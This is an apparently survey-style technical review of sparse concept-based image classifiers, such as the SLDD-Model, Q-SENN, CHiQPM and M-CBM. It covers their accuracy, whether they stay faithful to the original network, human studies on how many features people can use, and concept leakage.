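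One of these models had an average of only five non-zero weights per class, yet each ImageNet classification involved 3,019 concepts, or 70% of the vocabulary. The count is high because the thousand classes together have 5,000 non-zero weights, spread over about 4,300 concepts. If the weights fell on concepts at random, about 69% of the concepts would have at least one. Since a concept's value is hardly ever exactly zero, nearly all concepts with a non-zero weight affect some class score on every picture.

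The gate in their own model, UCBM, prevents this. The model works in four steps:

1. Extract a vocabulary of concepts from a trained network by non-negative matrix factorisation.
2. For a new picture, measure how closely the network's activations align with each concept.
3. Subtract a learned offset from each value, keep the $k$ largest results, and set the others to zero.
4. Calculate the class scores from the remaining concepts, using weights trained with an elastic-net penalty.

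On ImageNet, this left 42 of 3,000 concepts active on each picture, or 1.4%. On the bird pictures, it left 32% active, because the vocabulary was much smaller.

This version of the gate selects different concepts for different pictures, but always 42 of them, because Schrodi and colleagues set $k$ to 42. They also tested two gates that let the number vary by keeping every concept that exceeds a learned threshold, under a penalty that discourages large numbers. On ImageNet, these gates kept about 48 and 43 concepts on average. They preferred the fixed $k$ partly because no other setting then affected the number of active concepts, whereas with the other two gates every setting they varied did.

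They chose $k$ and the other settings to balance accuracy and sparsity, so 42 is not an estimate of how many concepts ImageNet pictures require. They give one reason to keep $k$ low. When they replaced the extracted concepts with random ones, the model still classified well if many could be active, but its accuracy fell quickly as $k$ decreased. With the extracted concepts, accuracy stayed high, which suggests that at low $k$ the model depends on what the concepts represent.

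In early experiments, the models relied too heavily on a single concept, so Schrodi and colleagues switched off concepts at random during training. This encourages a model to base its decisions on more of them. How evenly the 42 concepts contribute to a decision therefore depends partly on this training method.

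## How much accuracy and faithfulness does a small number cost?

Limiting each ImageNet class to about five features can lower a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points or leave it unchanged, depending mostly on whether the rest of the network can be adjusted to work with those few features. If it can, accuracy falls little, but the new model may no longer make its decisions the way the original did.

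Wong and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer, lost about two points of accuracy on ImageNet with 20 to 30 activations per class. Accuracy drops much further with five. When Norrenbrock and colleagues used the same solver on a ResNet-50 with an average of at most five activations per class, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 58.0%. During the original training, every class could use all 2,048 activations, so there was no reason for the information about a class to end up in five of them.

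### Adapting the network to a short list

Norrenbrock and colleagues recovered most of this loss by retraining the network. They first train it with an extra term in the loss function, called the feature diversity loss. They then select the features, fit the sparse last layer, and retrain the rest of the network to suit that layer. The resulting model, which they call the SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision"), has a vocabulary of 50 features and uses an average of at most five per class.

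The diversity loss discourages features from responding to the same part of a picture. Each final activation $f_l$ is the average of a map, in which $m^l_{ij}$ is the response of feature $l$ at position $(i,j)$. With $w_{\hat c l}$ for the feature's weight for the predicted class, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{div}}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij},\qquad \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_l}{\max f}\cdot\frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert_2}.$$

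The first fraction turns each map into shares that add up to 1. The other two give more influence to features that are strongly active and have large weights. Only the largest value at each position counts towards the sum. Suppose two features matter equally and each responds at a single position. Without the last two fractions, the sum is 2 if the positions differ and 1 if they coincide, so the loss favours different positions. On bird pictures, the diversity loss raised final accuracy from 83.4% to 84.0%. As a side effect, it discourages having separate features for a wing's colour and its pattern, which are different concepts in the same place.

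For ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues skipped this initial training and started from an existing pretrained network. Their results show separately how much each limit reduces performance.

| ImageNet accuracy | All 2,048 features available | 50 features available |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, no limit per class | 76.1% | |
| Five features per class, network unchanged | 62.2% | 44.8% |
| Five features per class, network retrained | 76.7% | 72.8% |

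(The 62.2% is somewhat higher than the 58.0% that the same paper gives in its comparison with other methods.)

Retraining raises accuracy by 28 points with a vocabulary of 50 features, and by more than 14 with the full vocabulary. After retraining, limiting each class to five features doesn't reduce accuracy, and the remaining loss of 3.3 points comes from the small vocabulary. The pattern is the same on four collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where using five features per class lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points when the model could choose from all 2,048 features, and by 1.3 to 2.7 points when it could choose from only 50. Norrenbrock and colleagues also varied both limits, and found that accuracy hardly changed with the number of features per class until that number fell below five. When they shrank the vocabulary, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, at a point that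 differed between collections.

### Why a small vocabulary matters

One easy way to classify well with few features per class is to make each feature respond to only one class. A network with 2,048 features and 200 bird species could have ten such features for each species. But a "goldfinch" feature like this explains a goldfinch label no better than an x-feature that copies the goldfinch score.

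In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) compared two sets of trained ResNet-50 weights from the PyTorch software library. They fitted a sparse last layer to each without changing the rest of the network. The older weights gave 58% accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 features per class, and the newer ones gave 66% with 1.1. But Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that the newer network's features are already class detectors with no conceptual meaning of their own.

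When a vocabulary has fewer features than there are classes, most classes can't have a feature of their own. If 200 species share 50 features and each species uses five, each feature describes 20 species on average. On ImageNet, the same settings give an average of 100 classes per feature. A small vocabulary therefore loses accuracy partly because its features have to describe more than one class.

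### Closing the gap with fifty features

Later models from the same group kept the limits of 50 features and five per class but restricted the weights further. In Q-SENN, a weight can only be $+\alpha$, 0 or $-\alpha$, with the same $\alpha$ for all classes. A stronger feature response then raises the scores of all its positively assigned classes equally, so the feature cannot single out one of them. Q-SENN also repeats the cycle of fitting the last layer and retraining the network several times. This tends to remove assignments based on coincidences in the training pictures, because each feature has to work for its other classes too.

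QPM goes further and gives every class exactly five features with equal weights. It selects the features and assigns them to classes by solving a single optimisation problem, which rewards features that correlate with their classes and penalises features that resemble each other. The most recent version, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), also requires many pairs of similar classes to share all but one of their features. The paper compares all these models using ResNet-50.

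| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, network unchanged | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

Accuracy mostly rose as the restrictions tightened, and CHiQPM is within a percentage point of the original network on ImageNet. The bird result might improve with a larger vocabulary. In a separate test on smaller images, Q-SENN's accuracy on birds rose from 84.7% to 86.4% when the vocabulary grew from 50 to 202 features, still with five features per class.

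Sharing features between similar classes creates a problem during training. If two species differ in only one feature, the network can distinguish them almost only by changing that feature. In an example with typical activations, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated that the training signal for the differing feature was about 4,000 times stronger than for the shared ones. The feature may then start to respond to anything typical of the species, not only to the difference it should represent. CHiQPM therefore adds a loss term that strengthens all the features of the correct class together and weakens the others. This term reduces the share of features active on an average bird picture from 40% to 22%, or about 11 of the 50.

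The few strongest features are enough to classify most images, but they can provide too little evidence for difficult ones. In a version of CHiQPM with three features per class, only the red eye distinguishes the shiny cowbird from the bronzed cowbird. On a photo where the eye is pale and hard to see, the model detects a black bird but has no good evidence for either species. CHiQPM can then output several species that share the features it found. To include the right species 88% of the time, it needs 1.2 species on average, about the same as a standard method that uses the model's scores directly. To include it 95% of the time, it needs 9.1, compared with 2.4 for the standard method.

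### Five concepts per decision

The models above limit the vocabulary and the number of features per class. De Santis and colleagues limit the number of concepts that contribute to a decision, as measured by the 95% coverage count. They also leave the original network unchanged and add a layer that predicts named concepts from that network's activations, followed by a sparse last layer.

M-CBM takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the network. The language model GPT-4.1 names each concept using ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't, then labels up to about 1,000 pictures for that concept. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model.

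De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three older concept bottleneck models at an average of five contributing concepts. The first was the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, and the second was DN-CBM, which takes its concepts from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and works only with CLIP. The third was VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, which De Santis and colleagues altered so that the concept labels no longer depended on the class. They did not test the altered version on ImageNet because labelling the images would have taken about 300 days on one graphics card.

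| Accuracy with five contributing concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, altered | 69.1% | 64.6% | |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM loses three or four points of accuracy on birds and ImageNet, and more on skin lesions. Some kinds of lesion are much more common than others in the images, so De Santis and colleagues also averaged the accuracy over the seven kinds. By that measure, accuracy falls from 75.4% to 70.1%.

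Most of this loss does not seem to come from keeping the list short. De Santis and colleagues repeated the test at six levels, from 5 to 30 contributing concepts, and averaged the results. M-CBM's average was higher than its result at five concepts by 0.5 points on birds, 1.5 on ImageNet and 2.8 on skin lesions, so more than half of the gap to the original network remained in each case. For the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, the average was higher than the five-concept result by 13 points on birds and 7 on ImageNet. A short list reduces accuracy much more when the concepts are badly chosen, although part of the gain from longer lists probably comes from leakage.

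Concepts taken from the network itself have an advantage because its activations already contain them. Oikarinen and colleagues asked a language model to list concepts for each class, so the list can include concepts that the network doesn't represent or that a picture can't show. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that lists written this way included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". The new layer is unlikely to predict such concepts, which matters more when a class depends on only five.

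The concept-prediction results support this explanation. De Santis and colleagues measured how often a model gives a higher concept score to a picture labelled as having the concept than to one labelled as lacking it. Guessing would be right half the time. On birds, M-CBM was right 90% of the time and the altered VLG-CBM 62%. On skin lesions, the figures were 81% and 73%. Better labels may account for some of the difference, because GPT-4.1 labelled the pictures for M-CBM and an object detector labelled them for the other model.

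Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached higher accuracy using a larger version of CLIP. They turned both the picture and the class name into concept values. Each class score adds up only the five concepts on which the picture and the class name match most strongly. Accuracy on ImageNet was 81.9%, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary linear layer on the same CLIP network. On birds the drop was much larger, from 84.5% to 75.0%.

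Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that using more concepts doesn't help if the vocabulary lacks the right ones. They trained a version of their model on general pictures with a fixed vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, didn't limit it to five contributing concepts, and tested it on birds without further training. It classified 36.3% correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP alone. They suggest that the general vocabulary may not cover the details that distinguish one bird from another.

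### Keeping the whole sum and reading only part of it

One can also shorten only the explanation, without limiting how many concepts the model uses. In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this by inserting a sparse autoencoder at one layer of a trained network whose layers allow an exact sum of contributions. They keep the network's weights fixed, and the later layers work with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than three points at every layer they tried.

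Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' autoencoder for the last part of their ResNet-50 has 16,384 concepts and allows 16 at each position in the picture. Different positions can use different concepts, so a picture divided into 49 positions could have up to 784 active concepts. Allowing more concepts improved accuracy, and earlier layers needed more than later ones to reach the same accuracy. These concepts are shared across all thousand class scores, but the researchers found that far fewer are enough to cover 80% of the positive contributions to the score being explained.

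Removing concepts in order of contribution also lowered the class score and accuracy faster than removing them as ranked by older estimates of importance. The concepts at the top of the list are therefore ones the model depends on.

Shortening this kind of list doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the model still uses every concept, but it makes the explanation less complete. At 80% coverage, the list omits a fifth of the positive contributions and all the evidence against the class. In the earlier example of the goldfinch with a streaked back, the list would leave out the streaks, even though they lowered the score by three points.

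### The same accuracy from the wrong concepts

A model can be accurate, use few concepts, and still be wrong about which concepts a picture shows. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied this using bird pictures that people had labeled for 312 attributes, such as an orange underside. Their models learn a switch for each attribute that determines whether it counts for a given picture. Some models get the attribute values from a predictor trained on the human labels, and others get them from CLIP, which compares the picture with the attribute's name.

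Two of these models learn the switches by the same method. They are almost equally accurate and use a similar number of concepts.

| Source of the concept values | Accuracy | Concepts per picture | Share that people had also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attribute predictor | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% |
| CLIP | 76.4% | about 14 | 18% |

CLIP was only slightly better than chance at telling which of these attributes a bird has. CLIP's values still differ between species, and the last layer can learn from those differences whatever the attributes are called. Panousis and Marcos call this flexibility, meaning a model's ability to improve its predictions by departing from what its concepts mean. The most accurate model in their main comparison, at 83.2%, used about 51 concepts per picture, and people had marked only 15% of them.

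They propose a single score, Clarity, to make such differences visible:

$$\mathrm{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1S+\dfrac1P+\dfrac1A},$$

where $S$ is the share of concepts that are switched off, $P$ is the share of switched-on concepts that people had also marked, and $A$ is the accuracy. A low value for any of the three pulls the whole score down. The model with the trained predictor scores 0.72 and the one with CLIP scores 0.38.

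However, Clarity depends only weakly on the number of concepts. With a vocabulary of 312, using 51 concepts instead of 11 lowers $S$ only from 0.97 to 0.84. If nothing else changed, the better model's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.69, even though a person would have almost five times as many concepts to check. Panousis and Marcos found that leaving $S$ out did not change the models' ranking.

They also asked 50 people to judge from the listed concepts alone whether a model had classified a picture correctly. People's confidence in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and with its $P$ (0.94). The published p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, too few to show that Clarity predicts confidence better than $P$ does. People were not more confident in more accurate models; the correlation was −0.47, which could easily be due to chance.

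### Similar accuracy, different decisions

Even when the concepts are right, a retrained model may decide differently from the network it came from. The clearest evidence comes from TravelingBirds, a set of bird pictures with artificial backgrounds. In the training pictures, the background is correlated with the species, so a network can learn to recognise the background. This correlation doesn't hold in the test pictures.

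| Accuracy on TravelingBirds | |
|---|---|
| Original network | 39.4% |
| Five features per class, network unchanged | 36.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 64.1% |
| Q-SENN | 67.3% |

The original network and the sparse layer on its unchanged activations both relied heavily on the backgrounds, while the retrained models relied on them much less. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that using fewer features even improved accuracy on these pictures, because the model no longer had the capacity to learn every misleading background. This makes Q-SENN a better classifier but a worse description of the original network. Their accuracies alone imply that the two models label at least 28% of the test pictures differently. Someone who read Q-SENN's five features per class as an explanation of the original network would miss the background, which often decided that network's label.

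On ordinary bird photos, the same paper reports 86.7% accuracy for the original network and 85.9% for Q-SENN. These are separately trained models, so the TravelingBirds result doesn't show that they also use different cues. The small accuracy gap doesn't rule that out, since the two may make different mistakes.

How much a model can differ from the original depends on how much of it the researchers change. FaCT keeps all of the network's weights and changes only the activations at one layer. M-CBM keeps the network up to its final activations but learns the concepts and a new last layer, which it trains on the true labels rather than the original network's output. The SLDD-Model and its successors retrain the whole network, also on the true labels. None of these training procedures rewards a model for repeating the original's mistakes.

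Published comparisons of these models mostly report accuracy. Norrenbrock and colleagues use "Fidelity" as a heading in Q-SENN's results, but they mean accuracy on the true labels. Studies of surrogates, such as those by Qi and colleagues and by Mutahar and Miller, more often report agreement with the original network.

The same check on a sparse model would only require running both models on the same pictures. It would be best to report the result separately for pictures the original gets wrong. On ImageNet, a model that matched all of the original's correct labels and none of its mistakes would still agree with it on 76% of the pictures.

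High agreement on ordinary test pictures also does not show that two models rely on the same features. If the TravelingBirds test had kept the backgrounds from the training pictures, a model that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds could have agreed almost every time. Telling them apart requires pictures in which the bird and the background indicate different species.

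## How many features can a person make use of?

The limit of five features per class in the SLDD-Model and its successors comes from psychology. Norrenbrock and colleagues reasoned that people can consider only seven aspects at once, plus or minus two, and chose the bottom of that range so that everyone could follow the model's decisions. They cite a 1956 paper, but it did not measure how many reasons a person can weigh.

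### What "seven, plus or minus two" measured

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on three abilities. The first is judging where a single stimulus, such as a tone, falls on a scale. People can tell apart about six pitches, five levels of loudness, four levels of saltiness, and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer between two marks. The average was about 6.5 categories. In the goldfinch example, this would limit how many shades of gold a person can reliably name, but not how many features they can consider.

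People can tell many more things apart when those things differ in several ways. Listeners who rated tones on six properties at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, could identify about 150 kinds without error. But the more properties people had to judge, the less accurately they judged each one.

The second ability is immediate memory. Someone reads out a list, one item per second, and the listener repeats it. People manage about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five one-syllable words. Miller argued that the limit applies to chunks, units the person already knows. The letters FBICIAUSA are nine chunks, or three for someone who recognises the abbreviations. One psychologist trained himself to repeat about 40 binary digits by regrouping them into larger numbers.

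The third ability is seeing at a glance how many dots are on a screen, which people do without mistakes for up to five or six dots. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven across these abilities was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later research lowered the figure for memory. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), puts the limit at three to five chunks. People can repeat seven digits partly because they rehearse and group them. Cowan's *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015), which quotes emails between the two, reports that Miller agreed. Miller had known in 1954 that one kind of memory test gave a limit of about four, but was "stuck with 7" because of the experiments on pitch and loudness. He also mentioned having to correct people who over-generalised his conclusions, including the billboard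 industry.

The limit also depends on what people have to remember. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, and one or two shaded cubes. If immediate memory set the limit for explanations, five features would be too many for some people and some kinds of feature.

### An explanation stays on the screen

In a memory test, the list is gone by the time the person answers, but the explanation of a classifier's decision usually stays visible next to the picture. A person can check the red forehead, then the golden feathers, then the forehead again, without having to remember much. Checking twenty features this way takes longer than checking five, but Miller's and Cowan's results don't imply that it becomes impossible at eight.

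Memory still matters when a person adds up the contributions in their head, compares the goldfinch's list with the canary's, or predicts what the model will do with the next picture once the list is gone. Chunks matter too, since a birdwatcher may see a red forehead, golden feathers and a black-and-white tail as one familiar pattern, while a beginner sees three separate things. A useful limit on the number of features therefore has to come from experiments in which people use explanations, and it may differ between tasks.

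### Time and careful checking

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct experiment on concepts, reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw photos of places and had to work out which of four scene labels a model had given each photo. Three groups got explanations that scored each label as a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "sky" or "skyscraper". People in these groups ticked the concepts they could see in the photo, and the screen showed the score for each label. A fourth group got ten example pictures for each label instead of concepts.

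| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts in the photo that people ticked | Correct predictions of the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

People with longer lists took more time overall but less per concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight. They also missed more of the concepts that were in the photo, though even people with eight concepts missed more than a quarter. This matters if the explanation is meant to let someone check whether each feature is present.

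The numbers 8, 16 and 32 are the total numbers of concepts used across all four labels. In one of the 32-concept explanations, a single label's score used only 19. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the size of a small vocabulary of concepts, so their results don't translate directly into a limit on features per class or per decision.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested explanations made of if-then rules. To keep people from relying on prior knowledge, they invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. They varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5), and the number of newly defined concepts a reader had to work through (1, 3 or 5). They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, but kept only the 52 to 70 per experiment who passed the practice questions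 and took no long breaks.

Each rule added about one second to the time people needed to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the explanation named a concept and then referred back to it than when it spelled the concept out every time. So the number of features may be a poor measure of how much effort an explanation takes to understand. Ten features that everyone recognises could well be easier to use than five whose meanings the reader has to learn first.

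### Predicting what the model will do

In the study by Lage and colleagues, longer explanations had no clear effect on accuracy. People given ten rules could work out the system's recommendation about as well as people given two. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the extra difficulty probably led mostly to slower answers.

Accuracy in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues was also flat, at 63% to 65% for all three list lengths, when guessing would give 25%. But the results don't show whether people can combine 32 concepts themselves, because a computer added up the scores for the concepts each person ticked and chose the label with the highest total. The researchers also used only photos for which ticking the concepts perfectly would give the right label. Missing one concept probably matters less when there are 31 others. Individual results varied so much,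 with standard deviations of 22 to 27 percentage points, that the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

The number of features did matter when people had to combine them in their heads. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the first, with 1,250 people, some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the model's formula, with a price for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. A further group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the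 model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

This is good evidence that a short formula is easier to simulate than a long one. But it compares only two and eight features, so it doesn't show where between them the difficulty begins. The two formulas also differed in more than length. For example, the longer one had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which may have confused people.

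### Catching the model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output did not help people notice when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their study. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the mistake, so the researchers used only the two-feature model in their follow-up, the fourth experiment.

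The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a message pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the price more, and those with a formula no longer did clearly worse than those without. The difference also didn't appear in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. These results suggest that warning people about an unusual input, or having them guess first without the model's help, may help them catch more errors than cutting the list from eight features to two.

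The short formula didn't improve people's decisions on ordinary apartments either. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Their estimates were no closer to the model's, even though most people would have done better by copying its predictions. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

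### What people say they prefer

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Participants saw a chart showing that longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 concepts with 28% and 32 concepts with 21%. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, which leaves about 12% for 4 concepts.

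The researchers recommend staying under 32 concepts. The evidence for that limit is people's preferences and how well they recognised concepts in photos. How accurately people predicted the model's output doesn't support it, because accuracy did not fall between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody used a 64-concept explanation for that task. The researchers note that a developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer list than their participants, who mostly knew little about machine learning.

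Later researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from these results than they support. Canizales and colleagues report that most of their explanations have eight concepts or fewer, and describe this as the range where people were most accurate. But eight was the smallest number tested in the prediction task, and people were less than two points more accurate with eight than with 16 or 32.

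Lage and colleagues found that people rated longer explanations as slightly harder to use. Going from two rules to ten changed the average rating by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Each new concept changed it by about 0.2 points, roughly as much as four extra rules.

### Seven heatmaps and one

In one experiment, showing people more explanatory heatmaps helped them sort pictures. The Oregon State group that developed x-features asked 30 people to sort pictures of gulls and of cells into groups. People saw the pictures with no heatmap, with one, or with seven. The researchers measured purity, the share of pictures that belong to the most common true category in their group. For the gulls, purity was 56% without a heatmap, 62% with one and 72% with seven.

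Participants had to learn a visual distinction that most people don't know, and several marked areas gave them more to look for. But the experiment only compared seven heatmaps with one, so three might have worked as well as seven, and fifteen might have worked better or overwhelmed everyone. Some of the gain may also have come from separating the evidence into parts, which a single heatmap can't do no matter how much of the bird it covers.

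### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments that vary only the number of concepts people see are hard to find. Researchers still test explanations on people, but mostly to compare methods. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people first classified beer reviews and news articles on their own. They then used one method's explanations to predict a model's output, and rated how understandable and helpful the explanations were. Each method had its own concepts, so comparing the methods doesn't isolate the effect of the number of concepts.

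The study by Panousis and Marcos has a similar problem. They asked people to judge from the concepts alone whether a model was right. To avoid overwhelming people, they showed at most 70 concepts at a time, marking each as supporting or opposing the model's decision. List length varied between models, and the shorter lists also tended to contain more relevant concepts, so people may have trusted those lists because they were short or because the concepts were relevant.

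The *ConSim* tests cover the widest range, from 3 to 500 concepts. In them, a language model took the place of people and saw only the most important concepts. Half of the examples were ones the classifier had got wrong, so that the language model could not succeed just by solving the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) nevertheless warns that language models can bypass the explanations in such tests. A language model also reads 500 concepts without getting tired or skipping any, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how many a person would check.

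## Can a small number of features hide what the model uses?

Suppose a concept bottleneck model explains every goldfinch label with a single concept, "striped wing". The concept has a high value on every picture of a goldfinch and a low value on all other pictures, including those of other birds with striped wings, so it is the goldfinch label under another name. By any of the usual measures, the decision depends on one feature, but this count is as uninformative as it would be for a feature that only copies the class score.

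This problem, called leakage, occurs when a concept's value carries information about the class beyond what the concept's name describes. Five features are a short explanation only if each one carries the information its name describes and little else. Otherwise, the model may be using dozens of visual cues combined into five numbers, just as the woodpecker x-feature combined a red spot and stripes.

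### How much one value can hold

A yes-or-no concept can only divide pictures into two groups, but most bottleneck models pass on a graded value, such as 0.83, which can hold much more. In principle, one graded value can tell any number of species apart, even with a linear last layer. Number the species 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the concept's value $f$ be the number of the species in the picture. Give species $n$ a weight of $2n$ and a bias of $-n^2$. Its score is then

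$$2nf-n^2=f^2-(f-n)^2,$$

which is highest for the species whose number is closest to $f$. On a picture of species 2, the first three species score 3, 4 and 3. This model has one non-zero weight per class and could classify 200 species perfectly, whatever name the concept has.

Real models don't go this far, because their training usually also rewards concept values that match the concept's labels. But values of 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "present", so the exact value can carry other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two yes-or-no concepts and a class label that is "yes" when at least one of them is present. When training put little emphasis on the concepts, the first concept's values followed the class label more closely than the concept itself.

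Parisini and colleagues also describe how this could harm a patient. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so the model may learn to store clues about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

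### Random words as concepts

When a model uses many concepts, its accuracy may not depend on what they mean. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to score how well each bird picture matched each of 512 phrases, then trained a linear layer to predict the species from the scores. Phrases of one to five random English words gave the same accuracy as bird attributes written by the language model GPT-3. Accuracy was almost as good with 256 random phrases but fell sharply with 64.

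Yan and colleagues also tried phrases with nearly the same meaning, made by putting random colours before the word "wings". These did worse than random words when there were many phrases and better when there were few. Similar phrases give overlapping information, so adding more of them helps little. The researchers suggest that random phrases work because their directions in CLIP's activations are nearly at right angles to each other, so each phrase measures something new about the picture, and with as many phrases as activations, almost no information is lost.

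They then searched for a small vocabulary of meaningful attributes. With 32 attributes for 200 species, they reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for a linear layer trained on 312 attributes that people had marked as present or absent. But a small vocabulary of sensible phrases can still mislead. In examples that Srivastava and colleagues published, this method explained decisions with attributes that didn't match the picture.

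### Why random features work

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the result. Take a network whose next-to-last layer has $d$ activations $z$, and any class score of the form $w^{\top}z+b$. Replace the activations with $k$ "concepts", each a weighted sum of the activations with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Then fit a new linear layer to these concepts so that it reproduces the class score as well as possible. Its expected squared error $E(k)$ satisfies

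$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most.

An example with two activations shows why the error reaches zero. Suppose the goldfinch score is $3z_1$, and two random concepts, "pizza" and "Tuesday", have the values $2z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Adding them gives exactly $3z_1$. The model's explanation for each goldfinch would give "pizza" and "Tuesday" equal weight, and its decisions would be the same as the original network's.

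With fewer concepts than activations, the new layer can only produce weights that are combinations of the $k$ random directions. Srivastava and colleagues show that these directions capture, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, where $d$ is the number of activations. Losing the rest of $w$ changes the score by at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared length of the lost part. For a network with 512 activations, this bound is 99% of its maximum with five random concepts, 75% with 128, 50% with 256, and zero with 512.

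The actual error can be well below the bound, since activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. A classifier can also be accurate despite large errors in its scores, as long as the correct class still scores highest. A classifier that uses random concepts may therefore be accurate even when $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

The ImageNet models of Oikarinen and colleagues and of De Santis and colleagues both have more concepts than the underlying network has activations (2,048). If the last layer used every concept, either model could reproduce the original network's scores no matter what the concepts were named. The models avoid this only to the extent that their last layers are sparse.

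### Comparing models at five features per class

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing bottleneck models at the same small NEC. They recommend five features per class, since a person can easily inspect that many. To see how well the limit works, they also tested an untrained concept layer with random weights.

| Accuracy with five features per class | Random features | Oikarinen and colleagues' model | Srivastava and colleagues' model |
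|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Photos of 365 kinds of place | 17.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |
| Birds, using CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, using a network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Limiting the number of features per class works fairly well on ImageNet. Random features averaged 62.0% accuracy over six levels from 5 to 30 features per class, but only 41.5% at five. On birds, with a network trained on birds, random features averaged 73.4%. They still reached 68.9% at five features per class, 15 points higher than a model with real concepts. An accuracy of almost 70% with five features per class is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

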